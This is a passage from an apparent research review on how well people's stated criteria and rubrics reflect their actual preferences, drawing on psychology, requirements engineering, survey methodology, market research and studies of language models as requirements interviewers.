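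But the experiment can't support a conclusion that strong. Each correlation covers only five details, so one unusual detail can change it a lot. The researchers also compared averages across people, which can hide individuals who knew what had influenced them. Critics later reanalyzed the data and found evidence that participants did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's own account also allows for accurate reports when the real influences are noticeable and plausible. Many rubric criteria describe influences like these, such as whether a travel plan stays within budget.

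### Stated weights and inferred weights

Researchers can check a person's stated weights by collecting many of their judgments and finding the weights that best reproduce them. In 1971 Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies that had done this, mostly with clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, and found serious discrepancies between the stated and inferred weights. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all of these studies had found at least some agreement. They attributed this agreement to professional training, since a stockbroker can recite the rules for valuing a stock without looking inward.

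Slovic and Lichtenstein's conclusion doesn't account for a weakness in the comparison. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that both sets of weights are reconstructions. One comes from asking the person and the other from fitting a statistical model to the person's choices, so a mismatch may be due to a bad model rather than poor self-knowledge. For example, if the expensive hotels in a set of travel plans are also the central ones, a traveler's choices can't show whether location or luxury was worth the money. Stated weights are also ambiguous because they depend on the range of options a person has in mind. Price matters less when two hotels differ by $5 a night than when they differ by $200.

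In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 30 family doctors in Britain could choose which information to look at before deciding on a prescription. What they looked up matched the weights they had stated, but not the weights a statistical model inferred from their decisions. The model may have estimated the weights wrongly. Or the doctors may have looked up what they believed was important and then given it less weight than they thought, in which case a rubric based on their statements would describe their intentions better than their practice.

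The most thorough recent test is more favorable to self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. A table described each pair of options on nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and how they had combined the attributes. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used a full weighted sum, but here only 40% did. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. The researchers allowed for these different methods when they modeled each person's choices.

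For homes, the average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films it was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the scientists' average guess was 0.44.

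Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's suspicion that people know no more about their reasons than an onlooker does. They showed other participants all the choices one person had made and paid them for estimating that person's weights accurately. For homes, the choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' estimates did, and for films five times as much. So a user can probably tell a developer something about their trade-offs that even a careful reader of their past choices would miss.

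The experiment's task was easier than writing a rubric in two ways. A table gave participants every attribute that could influence their choices, so they didn't have to think of any themselves. They also stated their weights after making 100 choices, and had been told at the start to watch how they chose, whereas people usually write a rubric before they see the answers. Some participants reported their weights almost perfectly and others did worse than chance. None of the personal traits the researchers measured reliably predicted who would do well, so a developer can't easily tell which users' weights to trust.

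A student thesis on food choices had a less favorable result. Farber (2026) gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes and also had them rank the attributes. The attribute people ranked first matched the one inferred from their choices to matter most in only 12.9% of cases. People may know less about why they choose food than about why they choose homes. But some of the mismatches may be errors in the inferred weights, because 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices in simulations to recover an individual's weights accurately.

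### When giving reasons changes the choice

Two experiments from the early 1990s suggest that people's preferences can change when they give reasons for them. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to very poor. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average correlation was only 0.11 among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argued that these students had noticed whatever was easy to describe and adjusted their ratings to fit it.

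The jam experiment is limited as evidence about what an individual wants, because a student can reasonably disagree with *Consumer Reports*. *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson et al., 1993) used a better standard, which was students' own satisfaction with what they chose. Students picked a poster to take home, and some first explained what they liked and disliked about the posters. Those who gave reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than students who had given no reasons. They may have favored the humorous posters because it is easier to explain why a joke is funny than why a painting is pleasant to live with.

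Both experiments involved only a few dozen students, so their exact figures deserve little weight. A later study, McMackin and Slovic's *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), reproduced the harm when people judged how much others would like advertisements, but found that giving reasons made people better at estimating unknown quantities. The harm may thus be limited to matters of taste. If so, written criteria would be safer for checking a drug dose than for choosing between two poems, and there would be reason to ask users which answer they prefer before asking them why.

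The poster experiment also points to preferences that Bond and colleagues' method cannot detect. Their master lists consist of phrases, so a tacit preference shows up as a missed item only if someone else has already put it into words. If the quality that makes a painting good to live with has no name, a student can neither list it nor tick it, and the researchers will count the student's list as complete. To find such preferences, researchers have to let people choose between real options, without a table of attributes, and see how many of the choices the stated criteria fail to predict.

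## Field and interview studies from software requirements

Software developers face a practical version of this test when a customer tries a finished product. Before anyone builds a booking system, for example, an analyst interviews the customer and writes a list of requirements, which state what the system must do. Testers later mark each requirement as met or not met, much as a judge does with a rubric. Engineers call this verification. They separately check whether the product does what the customer needs, which is called validation, and a product can pass verification but fail validation. Developers lose money when that happens, so they have studied the problem for decades in a field called requirements engineering.

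In software requirements work, finding out what customers want is called elicitation, and it takes more than writing down what they say. For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, Palomares, Franch and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies. The practitioners described trouble understanding customers' needs and keeping up as those needs changed.

The best figures on how often this goes wrong come from an international series of surveys called NaPiRE. In *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analyzed the 2014–15 round, in which one representative from each of 228 companies chose their five most critical problems from a list of 21. The most common choice was "Incomplete and/or hidden requirements", which 109 companies (48%) selected, and 43 of them called it a major cause of project failure. Fewer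 companies chose changing goals and requirements, but about half of those that did blamed them for project failure. In a 2018 Project Management Institute survey cited in *Req-Space* (2026), 35% of respondents also put inaccurate requirements gathering among the main causes of failed projects.

These figures show what practitioners blame, and nobody checked their answers against the projects. The NaPiRE respondents most often attributed hidden requirements to unqualified or inexperienced analysts. Only 20 of the 228 companies gave "customer does not know what he wants" as a cause of any of their problems. If the respondents are right, a better interviewer could have found many of the missing requirements. A company's requirements also come from many people, so a missing one may belong to someone the analyst never met. That can't happen when one person wants one answer from a chatbot, so the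 48% is weak evidence of how often an individual's rubric is incomplete.

### Kinds of unspoken knowledge

Requirements researchers call knowledge tacit when the customer has it but doesn't pass it on, for whatever reason. This broad use of the word covers unstated preferences as well as things the customer can't put into words.

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, use a finer classification that other researchers published in 2013. It sorts relevant information by whether the customer can express it, whether the customer has expressed it, and whether the customer and the analyst can each access it, meaning use it in reasoning or in deciding what to do. A customer may express something the analyst can't access, such as an unfamiliar technical term, or may have access to knowledge they can't express, such as how to do a job.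 The classification has four kinds of knowledge, and Ferrari and colleagues give an example of each from their interviews.

| Kind | Customer | Analyst | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Has expressed it | Has understood it | A customer asks for an app that shows how long until the next bus |
| Known unknown | Has not expressed it | Knows or suspects that the customer has it, and can ask | An official has a procedure for monitoring EU-funded projects, which the analyst has yet to hear about |
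| Unknown known | Could in principle express it but hasn't | Doesn't suspect that it exists | An art historian knows that many photographs of paintings exist only on paper, but thinks this irrelevant to the software |
| Unknown unknown | Is unaware of it | Is unaware of it | Neither side thinks about safety certification for a new kind of elevator |

The art historian mentioned the paper photographs only when the analyst happened to ask which file format they were in. He could easily say so once asked, which makes this the easy kind of unknown known for a checklist. The hard kind is something the customer knows but can't fully express. Ferrari and colleagues argue that the customer then often says something related, which the analyst finds odd or unclear.

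They based this on 34 interviews, all with the same analyst. The customers, 11 specialists in fields such as medicine and agronomy and 7 software engineers, brought their own ideas for software they wanted. The analyst found 232 fragments of these conversations ambiguous. In some, the analyst could not make sense of the words or reconcile them with what the customer had said before. In others, two meanings seemed possible. For example, one customer wanted a display of what was going on in "specific areas", which could have meant regions or topics.

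The riskiest cases were when the analyst settled on the wrong meaning. One customer wanted an automatic baby swing with a movement that could change. The analyst thought this meant the frequency of the movement, and learned that the customer meant its direction only when they later discussed the controls. The classification also includes cases where the analyst picks the right meaning without noticing any other, but these can't be detected from a conversation, and the researchers recorded none.

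The bus app shows how an ambiguity can reveal unspoken knowledge. Its customer also wanted to see where the bus was, and the analyst couldn't understand why anyone who knew the waiting time would need that. When asked, the customer explained that a late bus could be far away or stuck in traffic, and in traffic it might be better to travel some other way. The customer had requested the feature without stating its purpose. The researchers counted only 9% of the ambiguities with software engineers and 4% of those with specialists as leading to nothing new.

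Those percentages probably make the result look stronger than it is, because the same people held the interviews, created the categories and sorted the fragments. They present the work as a point of view, not a rigorous test. But the mechanism is plausible, and a finished rubric doesn't allow for it. A judge that reads "keep it informal" has to pick a meaning, as the analyst did with the swing, unless someone has set it up to ask.

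### Needs too obvious to mention

A customer may also leave something out because it seems too basic to mention. In the 1980s the Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano proposed a model of customer satisfaction based partly on this idea. People get angry when a product fails to meet a basic need but take no pleasure when it does. Their satisfaction rises with how well the product meets performance needs. Attractive features please people who didn't expect them. A hotel guest may ask for a larger room or a lower price, but hardly anyone asks for a door that locks. According to the model, people mostly state performance needs, because they take basic needs for granted and haven't imagined the attractive features.

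Kano's questionnaire avoids this problem by asking two questions about each feature: how the customer would feel if the product had it, and how they would feel if it didn't. Someone who is indifferent to having a lock but furious at not having one has revealed a basic need. However, the questions work only for features the researcher has thought of.

If Kano is right, a user's own rubric could leave out some of the things that matter most. This need not conflict with Bond, Carlson and Keeney's first study, in which students seldom forgot their top objective, because people asked what matters to them in a choice may well leave out anything that every option provides. As with the vase in the box-carrying robot's path, someone else can supply what the user omits, and anyone who knows hotels would add the lock.

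Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012), in *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, studied how much knowing a customer's field helps an interviewer. Two classes of final-year students interviewed classmates who played customers, and later interviewed real customers for their graduation projects. With real customers, teams that knew the field asked an average of 4.67 specific questions, such as what happens when a library reader returns a book late, while teams that didn't know it asked 1.00. The difference was smaller in the classroom, at 2.57 against 1.68. However, the researchers did not measure whether the extra questions uncovered more of what customers wanted.

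Knowledge of the field also had drawbacks. Some students skipped questions because the answers seemed obvious, and one later realized that this had meant deciding the answer for the customer. The students mentioned far more benefits than drawbacks, but five professional analysts, with 8 to 16 years of experience, all agreed that knowledge can leave an analyst with a fixed point of view. One admitted to sometimes interrupting customers and misunderstanding them as a result. Another said that the quickest way for a consultancy to earn its fee was to repeat its previous project. One of the analysts also doubted Kano's claim, reasoning that the customer would have brought up anything important.

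A language model that drafts a rubric is probably like the knowledgeable analyst, able to add what a traveler forgets to mention but prone to skip questions whose answers seem obvious.

### Asking, watching and showing

Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, reviewed experiments comparing ways of finding requirements and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective. Card sorting, ranking and having people think aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience made no clear difference, although Hickey and Davis, in *Elicitation Technique Selection*, had written that experienced analysts seem better at uncovering needs. The evidence for both findings is thin. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, did a larger review and found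 564 publications, but they took data from only 26 and could not combine the results in a meta-analysis.

Interviews can miss things that are obvious to anyone who watches the customer work. In *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023), Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues studied a project to replace the software that about 1,000 surveyors use at DNV, a company that inspects ships. The developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested new features with them by video call every two or three months. The researchers interviewed developers and surveyors, then followed seven surveyors at work for more than 80 hours, including through storage tanks and up crane towers.

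On board, surveyors recorded defects during short, unpredictable breaks, for example while a crew measured the gas in a tank. The defect-recording application worked, but it took so many taps that surveyors photographed defects or wrote them down by hand instead. DNV had also added a chat function, partly to collect what surveyors told each other about difficult cases. The surveyors used it for simple questions and phoned about difficult ones. In interviews, they had described a simpler and more regular job than the one the researchers saw.

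Most of what the researchers learned this way would fit on a checklist. "A surveyor can record a defect in a few taps" is a good criterion, and the surveyors could explain the problem once they were standing next to it. Intuition was harder to turn into criteria. One surveyor went straight to a ship's explosion-proof lights within minutes of boarding, found them worth checking, and attributed the decision to gut feeling. Surveyors told the researchers that only years of experience could teach this. The researchers could still list some of the clues, such as fresh paint, a tidy deck and signs of stress in the crew. They could not say how a surveyor combines them, so a checklist of the clues would still lack the trade-offs.

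To observe users, developers have to travel, buy protective equipment and stop writing code, and they may not see anything useful. Sporsem and colleagues believe that a few days on board would have saved many hours of development, but they didn't measure the saving. Observation also suits a product that a thousand people will use for years much better than it suits a single answer from a chatbot.

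A cheaper way to help people who know what they want only when they see it is to show them a prototype, a rough version of the product. The customer then only has to recognize faults, not foresee them. According to Palomares and colleagues, the NaPiRE surveys found that prototyping was one of the three most common techniques, along with interviews and workshops. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works, and DNV's experience suggests that the faults people recognize depend on where they try the product. DNV's surveyors had tried the new features at a desk, but the trouble with recording defects appeared on a ship.

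Language models make it easy to show people a draft. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) proposes that a model turn a customer's rough wishes into user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants to do and why, and that the customer check them immediately. This catches misunderstandings early, but the customer is still approving a written description and may dislike what developers build from it. Users who revise a rubric after reading a chatbot's answers come closer to testing a prototype, because they are reacting to the answers themselves.

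### Language models as interviewers

If a good interviewer can bring out what people leave unsaid, a model might be able to do the same for every user. In *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, conducted 33 interviews with people, mostly computer science students, who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. With a three-sentence prompt, the model drew out 61% of the requirements in full and another 13% in part, and made about as many mistakes as student interviewers with some training. With a longer prompt that included detailed guidelines, it made fewer mistakes but drew out fewer requirements.

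The participants had just read a description of their business, and the researchers took the requirements from the same description. The interviews therefore tested whether a model can get people to repeat what they have read, which is easier than getting them to say what they have never put into words. Every requirement came up in at least one of the interviews that used the short prompt. That is useful to a developer who can interview many people about one product, but a user who wants a rubric for their own purposes gets only one interview.

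The model also influenced the answers. It suggested features such as loyalty programs. When it asked one participant to describe how a customer would make a booking, the participant wasn't sure and asked for help, so the model wrote the scenario itself. As with the items that Bond and colleagues' students ticked, a transcript can't show whether the participant already had a preference or formed it on reading the suggestion.

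Models did much worse on a test with more hidden detail. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) took 101 descriptions of websites, removed many of the details, and had seven models interview a simulated user who knew the full version. Each model could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of the missing details. GPT-5.2 used almost all its questions and found 13%. Letting the models reason first made their questions more efficient but did not reliably uncover more details.

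The gap was widest for visual style. DeepSeek V3.2 found nearly half of the missing details about how a site should work and what it should contain, but only about 1% of those about style, and no model did better on style. The simulated user could have stated its style preferences, so the models seem to have missed them because they hardly ever asked, which should be easy to fix. All seven models are now out of date, and *From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports that a more systematic interviewing method, modeled on how experienced analysts work, raised the share of hidden requirements found on the same test by up to 33%.

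Jin and colleagues' simulated user is also a language model. They checked it against 33 interviews about a salon and a ski resort, apparently the ones from *LLMREI*. Its decisions about what to disclose agreed fairly well with the human participants' decisions, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But those participants were playing roles, and because every hidden detail came from a written description, even a perfect score would not show whether a model can find preferences that nobody has written down yet.

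Another approach is to have a model infer needs the customer never mentions. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) presents a system that reads transcripts of industry interviews and proposes features that could solve the problems people describe. Experts in the field thought 75% of these proposals could usefully automate work or save time. DNV's chat function would probably have passed the same test, since it had an obvious use, but the surveyors still preferred to telephone.

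## Surveys that compare stated priorities with choices

Surveys are a poor way to uncover hidden wishes because everyone gets the same fixed question, whereas an interviewer can follow up an unclear answer. But surveys are good for measuring how a question affects the answers, because researchers can give different versions to random halves of a sample.

### How the options change the answer

In 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published an experiment on what people most prefer in a job. Some respondents chose from a card with five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Others answered in their own words. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* reports that nearly 60% of their answers fell outside the five options.

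Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes how reading people a list changed their answers to a question about the 2008 US presidential election. When interviewers read out five issues and asked which had mattered most to people's vote, 58% chose the economy. Only 35% named it when they heard no list. People who heard the list could give an answer that wasn't on it, but only 8% did, compared with 43% of those who heard no list.

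Schwarz and Hippler (1990) point out in *Response alternatives* that people rarely use a survey's "other" option. They suggest that a list reminds people of things they would not otherwise consider, and that people also take it as a sign of what the researcher wants to know. So if a developer shows a user a draft rubric, the user is likely to give more weight to the items on it and less to any it omits. Adding a box marked "anything else?" probably won't correct this, since the students Bond and colleagues studied added little when simply asked to check for gaps.

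Open questions aren't necessarily better than lists. Someone who picks the economy from a list may have voted on it but would have forgotten to mention it if asked an open question. Schuman and Presser concluded that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions", in a passage quoted in Effortmark's *Book review* (2011). Pollsters sometimes ask an open question first and turn the most common answers into a list. That works well for describing a population, but it drops the unusual concerns that distinguish one person's criteria from another's.

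In 2010, New York City asked residents to choose between pairs of ideas for a greener city and let them add their own. The mayor's office supplied 25 ideas and residents submitted 464, including eight of the ten that scored highest. Residents' ideas were likely to take most of the top places because there were so many more of them, but a survey limited to the office's 25 would have missed all eight.

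Response scales also influence people's answers. Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 people how much television they watched a day. On a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16.2% reported more than two and a half hours. On a scale that started at "up to two and a half hours", 37.5% did. People seem to assume that the middle of a scale is typical and place themselves around it. Scales can presumably also shift ratings of how much a criterion matters, since those ratings are less concrete than hours of television.

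### Preferences that form during the questioning

Schuman and Presser also asked about an obscure trade bill. They estimated that around 30% of the public will give an opinion on a law they know nothing about, unless the question offers "don't know" as an answer. These people guess what the law is for and respond sensibly to their guess. The psychologists Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued that people form many preferences for complex or unfamiliar things in a similar way, working them out on the spot with whatever method suits the task rather than looking them up on a mental master list.

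The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, in which people rank the same two options differently depending on how someone asks. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safe bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average, each bet is worth 9 chips:

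$$\tfrac{11}{12}\times 12-\tfrac{1}{12}\times 24=9,\qquad \tfrac{2}{12}\times 79-\tfrac{10}{12}\times 5=9.$$

Players chose the two bets about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet asked more for the long shot. Suppose one of them prices the safe bet at 9 chips and the long shot at 12, and would trade at those prices. The experimenter can sell this player the long shot for 12 chips, then exchange it for the safe bet, which the player prefers. The experimenter can then buy the safe bet back for 9 chips. This leaves the player with 3 fewer chips and no bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

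Because prices are amounts of money, people pricing a bet seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downward too little. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like movie passes and restaurant dinners rather than money. People are also often unsure what a bet is worth to them (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2015, *Preference Reversals*). Reversals happen because of this uncertainty, and most go in the same direction because people overprice bets.

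The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the effect with a list of 13 possible objections, but still found it. Others eventually eliminated it in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency, which is training that few people who write a rubric get.

Another of Slovic's examples is closer to setting weights. When people chose between two highway safety programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in a number to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. People favor whatever they consider most important when they choose, but filling in a number makes them think about amounts. Weighting a rubric is more like filling in the number, while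 picking the better of two answers is a choice. A user's weights and choices can therefore disagree without either being a mistake.

If preferences don't exist before questioning, a checklist cannot misreport them. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended multi-attribute utility theory, the method behind weighted criteria, as a way to build values carefully. This is a good argument for using rubrics in unfamiliar decisions, where a considered list may be a better guide than a quick choice. But using them to build values also gives more influence to whoever drafts the list. The philosopher MacLean raised the same concern about doctors, who help create their patients' preferences when they explain treatments.

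### Preferences that experience makes stable

The researchers who developed this view accept that it has limits. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue in *Constructive consumer choice processes* that consumers often lack well-defined preferences, but acknowledge that people have firm and stable preferences for some things. In 2008 Simonson, who had helped to establish the constructed view, argued that the field had overstated it by designing experiments to produce striking effects.

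Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree with Simonson. They suggest that people have lasting dispositions toward general qualities and work out the details when they choose. Someone may always have wanted a fast computer but decide how many processor cores they want only in the shop. A traveler may know they want a restful trip but decide that this means free afternoons only after seeing the plans. This is a problem for rubric writers, because a judge can check for free afternoons much more easily than for restfulness.

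Experience helps people settle the details of what they want. A first-time parent may not know whether a heavy or a light stroller is better, but a parent who has pushed a heavy one up the stairs has a firm opinion. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) studied this process using annoying noises, which nobody had experience of choosing. The noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points students earned for listening.

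In the first stage, some of the 84 students only read descriptions of the noises, while others also heard them. A third group chose from pairs in which one noise was clearly better, and a fourth had to make real trade-offs, such as accepting a louder noise for more points. All the students then compared 45 pairs of new noises. Preferences stabilized fastest among those who had faced real trade-offs. A user might therefore write a more reliable rubric after making some difficult choices between answers than after only reading a few. A stable preference isn't necessarily a good one, though, because people can settle into an arbitrary habit.

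### Ratings, conjoint analysis and personal scorecards

Companies lose sales when they misjudge their customers, so market researchers have a financial reason to find out which measure of preferences works best. The simplest method is to ask people how important each feature is, but people can rate every feature as important without revealing what they would give up.

Conjoint analysis avoids this by having people judge whole products and working out the weights from their judgments. The researcher first chooses the attributes and a few levels of each, then builds a set of products in which the attributes vary independently. Suppose a traveler rates these four trips from 0 to 10:

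| Price | Hotel | Afternoons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | Central | Planned | 6 |
| $600 | Outlying | Free | 8 |
| $900 | Central | Free | 7 |
| $900 | Outlying | Planned | 1 |

The two cheap trips have an average rating of 7 and the two expensive ones 4, so the lower price adds 3 points. The same calculation gives 2 points for a central hotel and 4 for free afternoons. Adding these points to the worst trip's rating of 1 predicts how the traveler would rate trips they never saw. A cheap trip with a central hotel and free afternoons, for example, would get a 10. Real studies use more products, often ask people to choose between them instead of rating them, and use statistical methods to estimate how much each feature adds.

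The researcher could learn that free afternoons mattered most to the traveler without the traveler saying so, but only after thinking to include afternoons as an attribute. Conjoint analysis can therefore correct the weights on a list, but it can't identify criteria the list is missing. Its weights, like stated weights, depend on the range of options.

Self-explicated scoring is almost a personal rubric. People rate how desirable each level of an attribute is, then say how important each attribute is, often by dividing 100 points among the attributes. A product's score is the weighted sum of its ratings. Suppose the same traveler gives 50 points to price, 30 to the hotel and 20 to afternoons. The cheap, central trip with planned afternoons scores 80, and the expensive, central trip with free afternoons scores 50. The conjoint weights reverse this ranking, with scores of 6 for the first trip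 and 7 for the second.

Self-explicated scoring has predicted choices surprisingly well compared with conjoint analysis. In *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement*, Srinivasan and Park (1997) studied MBA students choosing jobs. They expected to improve on the students' self-explicated scores by adding a conjoint analysis of each student's most important attributes. The self-explicated scores alone predicted slightly better than the combination, although the difference was not statistically significant. A few years later, Sattler and Hensel-Börner reviewed the published comparisons and found that most did not show conjoint analysis to be superior.

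One likely reason is fatigue. Jobs can differ in a dozen ways, and people who rate many complete descriptions tend to ignore most of the differences. Scoring one attribute at a time is easier. How researchers ask for the weights also matters. In *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (Netzer and Srinivasan, 2011), people ranked the attributes and then divided points between two at a time. This predicted choices better than older self-explicated and conjoint methods.

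These results are among the best evidence for written criteria. However, they come from products and jobs that a table of attributes can describe fairly completely, and both methods use the same attributes. The results show that people can weight a good list about as well as a statistical model can, but they don't show whether the list leaves out something important.

### What people say they would pay

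Surveys also ask people to put a price on what they want. The gap between the price people state and the price they pay is called hypothetical bias. List and Gallet combined 29 experiments in 2001 and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. A few very large gaps can greatly raise such an average. In 2005 Murphy, Allen and colleagues analyzed 28 studies and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was only 1.35.

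The gap is smaller still for ordinary consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The overstatement was larger with indirect methods such as conjoint analysis than with direct questions, although marketing researchers had commonly assumed the opposite.

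The bias was larger for expensive products and specialty goods, so it could distort people's rankings. A uniform 21% overstatement would leave the rankings right, and a rubric needs only relative weights. People may also exaggerate most where a wish sounds admirable. In an experiment that Slovic describes, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Similarly, a user can add "cites opposing views" to a rubric without giving anything up at the time, and notices the drawback only when the answers get longer.

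### Stated ideals and real partners

Psychologists have studied stated preferences for romantic partners more closely than most others. Most people have thought about what they want in a partner, and the choice matters a great deal to them. In surveys, men place more importance on physical attractiveness than women do, and women place more on earning prospects.

Eastwick and Finkel (2008), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, tested whether people's stated ideals for a partner predict attraction. They had 163 students state their ideals, then meet potential partners on four-minute speed dates and report on their romantic lives over the following month. The students' stated ideals showed the usual difference between men and women, but attractiveness and earning prospects were linked to romantic interest about equally strongly in both sexes. Students who had rated a trait as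 especially important were no more influenced by it than anyone else. Eastwick and Finkel compared this to Nisbett and Wilson's argument about self-knowledge.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Eastwick, Luchies and colleagues also found little difference between the sexes. Across many studies, the correlation between a person's attractiveness and how positively others evaluated them as a partner was about 0.40 for both men and women. For earning prospects, it was about 0.10. The difference between the sexes averaged 0.03.

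Critics replied that students at a speed-dating event are too much alike: almost all have decent prospects, so nobody has to reject a partner for lacking them. *Mate Preferences Do Predict Attraction and Choices in the Early Stages of Mate Selection* (Li, Yong and colleagues, 2013) used online chats and speed dates that included people with low social status or low attractiveness. The usual sex differences then appeared, and people who said they valued a trait more also gave it more weight in their choices. Stated criteria may therefore work better for ruling out bad options than for choosing among acceptable ones. In a rubric, that would favor minimum requirements over a long list of weighted extras.

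In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel used a machine-learning model to predict attraction at speed-dating events from more than 100 traits and preferences that people had reported beforehand. The model could partly predict who would be popular and who would like their dates in general, but not who would especially like whom.

Sparks, Daly and colleagues (2020) came close to testing personal checklists in *Negligible Evidence That People Desire Partners Who Uniquely Fit Their Ideals*. Participants named the three qualities most important to them in a partner, then evaluated people they knew or met on a blind date. They liked people who had those qualities, but they liked people who had another participant's three qualities about as much. The lists described what makes someone attractive in general and added very little about what the person who wrote them wanted.

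The largest test so far changes this conclusion somewhat. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2025) collected data from 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how much they wanted each of 35 traits, and rated a current or potential partner on the same traits. The researchers measured how closely the pattern of the partner's traits matched the participant's ideals. A match one standard deviation closer predicted a romantic evaluation 0.19 standard deviations more positive, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences between evaluations.

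Part of the effect came from tastes that most people share. When the researchers accounted for how well the partner matched the average person's ideals, the figure for the participant's own ideals fell to 0.11. For single traits, the average effect was 0.04. So stated ideals contain some information about the individual, which the 2008 study had too few people to detect reliably, but each trait contributes only a little of it. The effect was about as large for people who had stated their ideals before their relationship began, so it doesn't seem to come only from people adjusting their ideals to fit their partner.

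The study also compared how important people said a trait was with how strongly it predicted their evaluations. Both men and women underestimated the importance of attractiveness, women more so. Women overestimated the importance of earning potential, and men underestimated it. But participants rated their own partners' traits, and someone in love may well see a partner as more attractive than other people do. A strong link between attractiveness and desire can therefore mean that looks matter more than people say, or that desire changes how a partner looks to them.

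## Direct comparisons of checklist scores and overall judgments

People's stated ideals only slightly predicted which partners they would like. Lists of criteria have a much better record at predicting outcomes that researchers can check later, such as a student's grades or a patient's survival. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared experts' overall judgments of a file with formulas that add up weighted facts from the same file. The formulas usually predict at least as well, which is the best evidence for dividing a judgment into parts.

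### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons of formulas with expert judgment in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Experts often matched the formula but did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

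The formulas don't even need carefully chosen weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how highly professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' later ratings, although Dawes could use the committee's ratings for only 23 students. A formula that combined test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.38 with statistically fitted weights and 0.48 with equal weights. In another study, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. A formula with equal weights reached 0.60, and formulas with random weights of the correct sign averaged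 0.51.

Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because they also fit the accidents of a small sample. Dawes puts the minimum at 15 or 20 cases for each criterion. Changing the weights also changes the ranking less than one might expect. Suppose *x* and *y* are uncorrelated criteria with the same spread. One formula counts *y* double and the other counts *x* double, yet their scores still agree closely:

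$$\operatorname{corr}(x+2y,\;2x+y)=\frac{2+2}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}}=0.80.$$

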